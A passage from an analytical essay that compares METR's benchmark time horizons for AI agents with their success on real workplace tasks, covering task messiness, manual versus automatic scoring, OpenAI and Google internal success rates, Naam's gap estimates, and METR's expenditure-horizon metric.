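Even if every fault in a benchmark were corrected, its tasks wouldn't resemble ordinary work. Lee points out that in real workplaces, tasks connect to other tasks, goals change along the way, and people may disagree about whether the result is good. How well time horizons predict a model's performance on such work depends on whether an hour of it is harder for the model than an hour-long test task.

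### The features METR counted as messiness

Kwa and colleagues acknowledged five systematic differences between METR's tasks and real ones, in a passage that Witkin quotes to argue against them. In METR's tasks, software does all the scoring, no other agents take part, resources are rarely scarce, mistakes rarely do much harm, and the environment seldom changes unless the solver changes it.

To find out how much such differences matter, they checked each HCAST and RE-Bench task for 16 features of messiness:

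- Setting: the task comes from real life, the situation is new, the environment changes by itself, a resource is limited, the solver has to coordinate with others in real time, or something in the environment exploits weak play.
- Mistakes: some can't be undone, or the solver can't easily start again.
- Feedback: software alone can't score the result, the instructions don't spell out the scoring, the solver has no ready way to check its work, the solution has to work in cases nobody mentioned, or it is hard to tell what difference an action made.
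- Solver: it has to seek out information, improve its own skills or modify itself.

Each feature adds one point to a task's score. The average task scored 3.2 and none scored above 8. Kwa and colleagues thought that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15.

Models did worse on messy tasks than the length of the tasks predicted, and each extra point of messiness lowered the success rate by about 8 percentage points. For a model whose curve has a slope of 0.6, a drop of that size near 50% success is equivalent to making the task about 1.5 times as long. A task with 8 points of messiness would then be as hard as a task of average messiness six times its length. At 12 points, which is in the range of the research paper, the multiple would be 27, but that figure is an extrapolation because no task in the collection was anywhere near that messy.

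Success rates rose at similar speeds on the more and less messy tasks, so messiness did not slow progress. The messiness scoring is crude, because it gives a task's need for real-time coordination the same weight as its coming from a real-life source.

*Exploring the capabilities spike with METR's time horizon* tested whether other task features could explain the differences between models' actual success on each task and the success their fitted curves predicted. It averaged these differences over four models, from Claude Opus 4.5 to GPT-5.3-Codex. The features included how close a task was to the models' training data and whether a solver could easily check its exact score. The author called the first results unpromising. METR's tasks may be too similar in these respects for the features to explain much, so a fair test would need some very messy tasks.

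### Work that passes the tests but isn't usable

Automatic scoring is the easiest of these differences to study, because people can score the same work again by hand. In August 2025, METR had Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempt 18 real tasks from open-source projects and scored the results both automatically and by hand. The model's code passed the projects' tests 38% of the time. Under holistic scoring, in which a reviewer judges whether the whole contribution is good enough to use, none of it was ready to merge. Common problems were missing tests, poor documentation and bad formatting.

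METR estimated that a person would need 20 to 30 minutes to fix the code that passed the tests, about a third of the time an experienced developer would need for the whole task. The model therefore delivered less than a score of 38% suggests, but it had done much of the work, which a score of zero would not reflect.

Later models had the same problem. *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026) reports that maintainers rejected half of the code changes that had passed SWE-bench's tests, because the code was poor or broke the project's conventions. If maintainers rejected half at every task length, a model would have to pass every automatic test to reach 50% under their scoring, so it would have no 50% horizon. In practice, they probably reject a smaller share of short changes. Maintainers also send back people's work, so a fair comparison would have them review human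 and model changes without knowing which were which.

### Success rates inside OpenAI and Google

AI companies can see how their agents do on the tasks that employees actually give them. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gave these estimates of how often agents completed research tasks without human help:

| Estimated human working time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
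| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026), an earlier report with the same main title, describes how OpenAI first produced such figures. An AI agent judged whether each task had succeeded, and OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. OpenAI sorted tasks by the estimated time a human would take, but did not say who or what made the estimates. It updated its method for the November figures, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), so the two reports' success rates aren't directly comparable.

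Leaving out uncertain outcomes probably removes some of the messiest work, since messy work often has no agreed outcome. An automatic judge can also rate bad work as good. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* notes that apparently finished assignments can contain mistakes that take people a lot of work to correct. Both problems would make the agents look stronger than they are.

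Counting only unaided successes has the opposite effect. In the September data, more than half of the successful 4-to-8-hour tasks involved at least one human intervention. If exactly half of all successes needed help, a 13% success rate without help would mean 26% overall. METR's agents don't get help either, but their instructions are meant to be complete. In ordinary work, an intervention may correct the agent or supply something the researcher forgot to mention.

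We can roughly estimate OpenAI's internal time horizon by treating each band as its geometric midpoint and drawing METR's curve through the two points for each month. The 50% horizon rises from about 51 minutes in March to 2.2 hours in October, doubling every five months, which is close to METR's trend. The 80% horizon rises only from 13 minutes to 16. But a slope based on two points is unreliable, and if we assume that March and October share one slope, both horizons double about every three and a half months.

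OpenAI cautions that its researchers may have changed what they assign to agents, so none of these growth rates isolates improvement in the models.

Google DeepMind published a similar chart when it released Gemini Argon, but for only one period. In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam puts the 80% horizon on Google's tasks at around nine minutes.

### Naam's gap of 33 to 41 times

Naam uses these data to argue that charts based on METR's benchmark badly mislead people about what AI can do at work. At 80% success, he puts OpenAI's internal horizon at 16 minutes, and he calculates that benchmark-based estimates are 33 times longer for OpenAI and 41 times longer for Google. These figures imply benchmark-based horizons of about 9 hours for OpenAI and 6 hours for Google.

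Naam extrapolates the 9 and 6 hours from the Epoch Capabilities Index, counting every five points as a doubling of the time horizon. An error of five points would halve or double the gap. The longest 80% horizon on METR's chart in his essay is 4 hours, for Claude Mythos Preview in early 2026. With that horizon, the gaps would be 15 and 27 times, though the models in use by autumn were presumably stronger than Mythos Preview.

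Naam also adjusted the 16 minutes, raising OpenAI's figure to allow for ambiguous or unsolvable requests and for errors in the agents' tools. This narrows the gap. He describes no such adjustment for Google.

The size of the gap also depends on the choice of an 80% success rate. METR's 50% horizons have usually been 4 to 6 times its 80% horizons, so a benchmark-based 80% horizon of 9 hours suggests a 50% horizon of roughly 35 to 53 hours. That is 16 to 24 times the 2.2 hours estimated above for OpenAI's own tasks, which is a smaller gap than at 80%.

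If both horizons grew at the same speed, a 33-fold gap would equal five doublings, or a delay of 20 months at four months per doubling. Naam argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than the benchmark trend predicts. This may be true at 80%, but success on tasks of 2 to 4 hours doubled between March and October, and success on longer tasks nearly tripled. The agents seem to have improved quickly at long tasks while still failing too many of the short ones, which mostly determine an 80% horizon.

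### Whose hour it is, and which tasks get handed over

Part of the gap may come from how the tasks were labeled rather than from the tasks themselves. METR times people who are new to a project, and in its small comparison contractors took 5 to 18 times longer than maintainers. If OpenAI's estimates refer to researchers who already know the project, a task labeled 16 minutes might take a newcomer between 80 minutes and almost 5 hours, and the gap would shrink from 33 times to between about 2 and 7 times.

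Naam acknowledges this objection, noting that METR expected experts to be up to ten times faster, but replies that the gaps he found are much bigger. They are, but dividing 33 by 10 leaves a gap of only about 3. If the estimates already assumed a newcomer, context explains none of the gap. Anyone publishing such data in future should state what kind of person the hours refer to, because this could change the answer more than any other correction.

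A manager deciding what to delegate to an agent may care only about how long the tasks it can complete would take her own staff, since they already know the project. Measured this way, the agent's time horizon is short.

Requests that nobody could complete have a large effect on the 80% horizon. The model in the earlier worked example has a 50% horizon of 4 hours and an 80% horizon of 48 minutes. Suppose that some share of requests are impossible at every length.

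| Impossible requests | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 hours | 48 minutes |
| 10% | 3 hours 5 minutes | 22 minutes |
| 15% | 2 hours 39 minutes | 10 minutes |
| 20% | 2 hours 13 minutes | None |

If 15% of requests are impossible, the model has to succeed on 94% of the others to reach 80% overall, which it does only on very short tasks. Raising the share of impossible requests from 10% to 15% more than halves the 80% horizon in this example. The size of Naam's gap therefore depends a good deal on how many of the failures he attributes to the request or the tools, although he says that the uncertainty in his adjustment doesn't change his conclusions much. Google's nine-minute figure could still include the whole effect of such failures.

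Not every failure on an ambiguous request should be excused. A good colleague would notice that the request is unclear and ask, so an agent that guesses has failed at part of the job. Failing a request that has no solution is not the agent's fault. A failure caused by a broken tool reveals little about the model, but it still leaves the researcher without a result.

The tasks people give agents aren't a random sample of their work. An agent will look weak if researchers do the simple parts themselves and give it the bugs they are stuck on, and strong if they delegate only what they have learned agents do well. OpenAI reported in September that researchers were increasingly delegating longer and higher-level tasks. If those tasks are also harder than earlier tasks of the same length, success rates on delegated tasks understate how much agents have improved.

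METR's trial with open-source developers suggests a way to separate these explanations. Researchers could list the tasks and write the instructions in advance, then randomly assign each task to an agent or a person. This would prevent anyone from choosing the agent's tasks after seeing what it is good at. Timing both a project member and a newcomer on the tasks assigned to people would show how much context matters.

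### Differences between kinds of work

Even a correct average gap would be a poor guide to any particular job. OpenAI's estimates for August to October, as EconoTimes and TechRadar report them, vary widely by type of work. Some estimates are for broad categories and others are for specific tasks.

| Kind of work | Success without human help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Communication | 69% |
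| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Writing code for inference and serving | 25% |

If the monitoring and serving tasks took people equally long, the difference between 79% and 25% would be as large as the effect of making a task 16 times longer, at a slope of 0.6. They may not, since monitoring a training run could well involve many short checks. Comparing success rates for each kind of work within a single time band would show whether task length explains the difference.

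METR found larger differences between domains. Its horizons for operating a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software, so a model with a 4-hour horizon in software would have a horizon of about 2 to 6 minutes on those tasks. METR reports similar exponential trends across the domains it examined, but expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to span several orders of magnitude. The 33-fold gap between a software benchmark and mixed research work is large, but benchmarks already differ from one another by that much.

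### Work that calls for judgment

Some work is hard to score because its value depends on judgment. One example is designing new AI evaluations, which Kinniment and colleagues had models attempt for METR's update of 20 November 2026.

Newsroom America, summarizing MIT Technology Review, reports that METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on this task, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. METR's employees found none of the designs useful, so the bar must be lower than usefulness. A count of useful designs would not show this progress, because it is still zero.

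This work may be harder for models than its length suggests because of how they are trained. Reinforcement learning has driven much of the progress in coding and mathematics, where software can check an answer. It is harder to apply when nobody can define success well or confirm it quickly, as when a researcher chooses a new direction. This would be a real difference in difficulty, and it would remain after correcting for context and faulty requests.

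The size of the difference is still unclear. METR's employees specialize in evaluation and may reject most people's designs too, so it would be useful to mix designs by human newcomers in with the models' designs for comparison. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish.

### Comparing spending instead of time

Tasks could be measured by price instead of time, but on SWE-Lancer the price of a job did not predict whether models succeeded. A price reflects what a client was willing to pay, which can depend on urgency as well as the amount of work.

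METR's expenditure horizon is the budget at which an AI agent and people achieve the same improvement, as The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* explains. Agents tend to be cheaper for small improvements, but their returns diminish faster, so people are better value above that budget.

METR estimated the work behind improvements in the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Volunteers had cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes through 82 recorded improvements. METR interviewed two of the most active contributors and separately had Claude Opus 4.6 estimate the work each improvement took. Both methods gave about 16 hours per 1% speedup, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour.

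Six models then worked on the code as it stood in March 2026, with up to $10,000 per run for computing and operating costs. The apparent gains from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 turned out to be noise. GPT-5.5 achieved a speedup of about 1% and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5%. The models' estimated expenditure horizons ranged from zero to $3,300, which would be enough to pay people for a speedup of about 1.3%.

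The expenditure horizon avoids several problems with time horizons. It counts partial progress, so METR doesn't need tasks that a model can finish. The contest's total speedup of 33 times equals about 350 successive gains of 1%. At 16 hours each, these would take 5,600 hours, or almost three working years. METR could hardly pay several people to attempt a task that long. The contributors reported that they spent most of their time on ideas that didn't work. The expenditure horizon includes that time, whereas METR's task lengths leave out failed attempts.

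However, the result depends heavily on how much people must spend to get a 1% speedup, which METR calls very uncertain. Suppose an agent's first $1,000 buys a 1% speedup and each doubling of its spending adds another 0.2 percentage points. The expenditure horizon is then about $3,400 if people need $2,500 per 1%, and $8,000 if they need $5,000. The cost to people may well have been above average by March 2026, since the easiest improvements were probably gone. If so, METR's figures understate how well the agents compare with people on the problem they were given.
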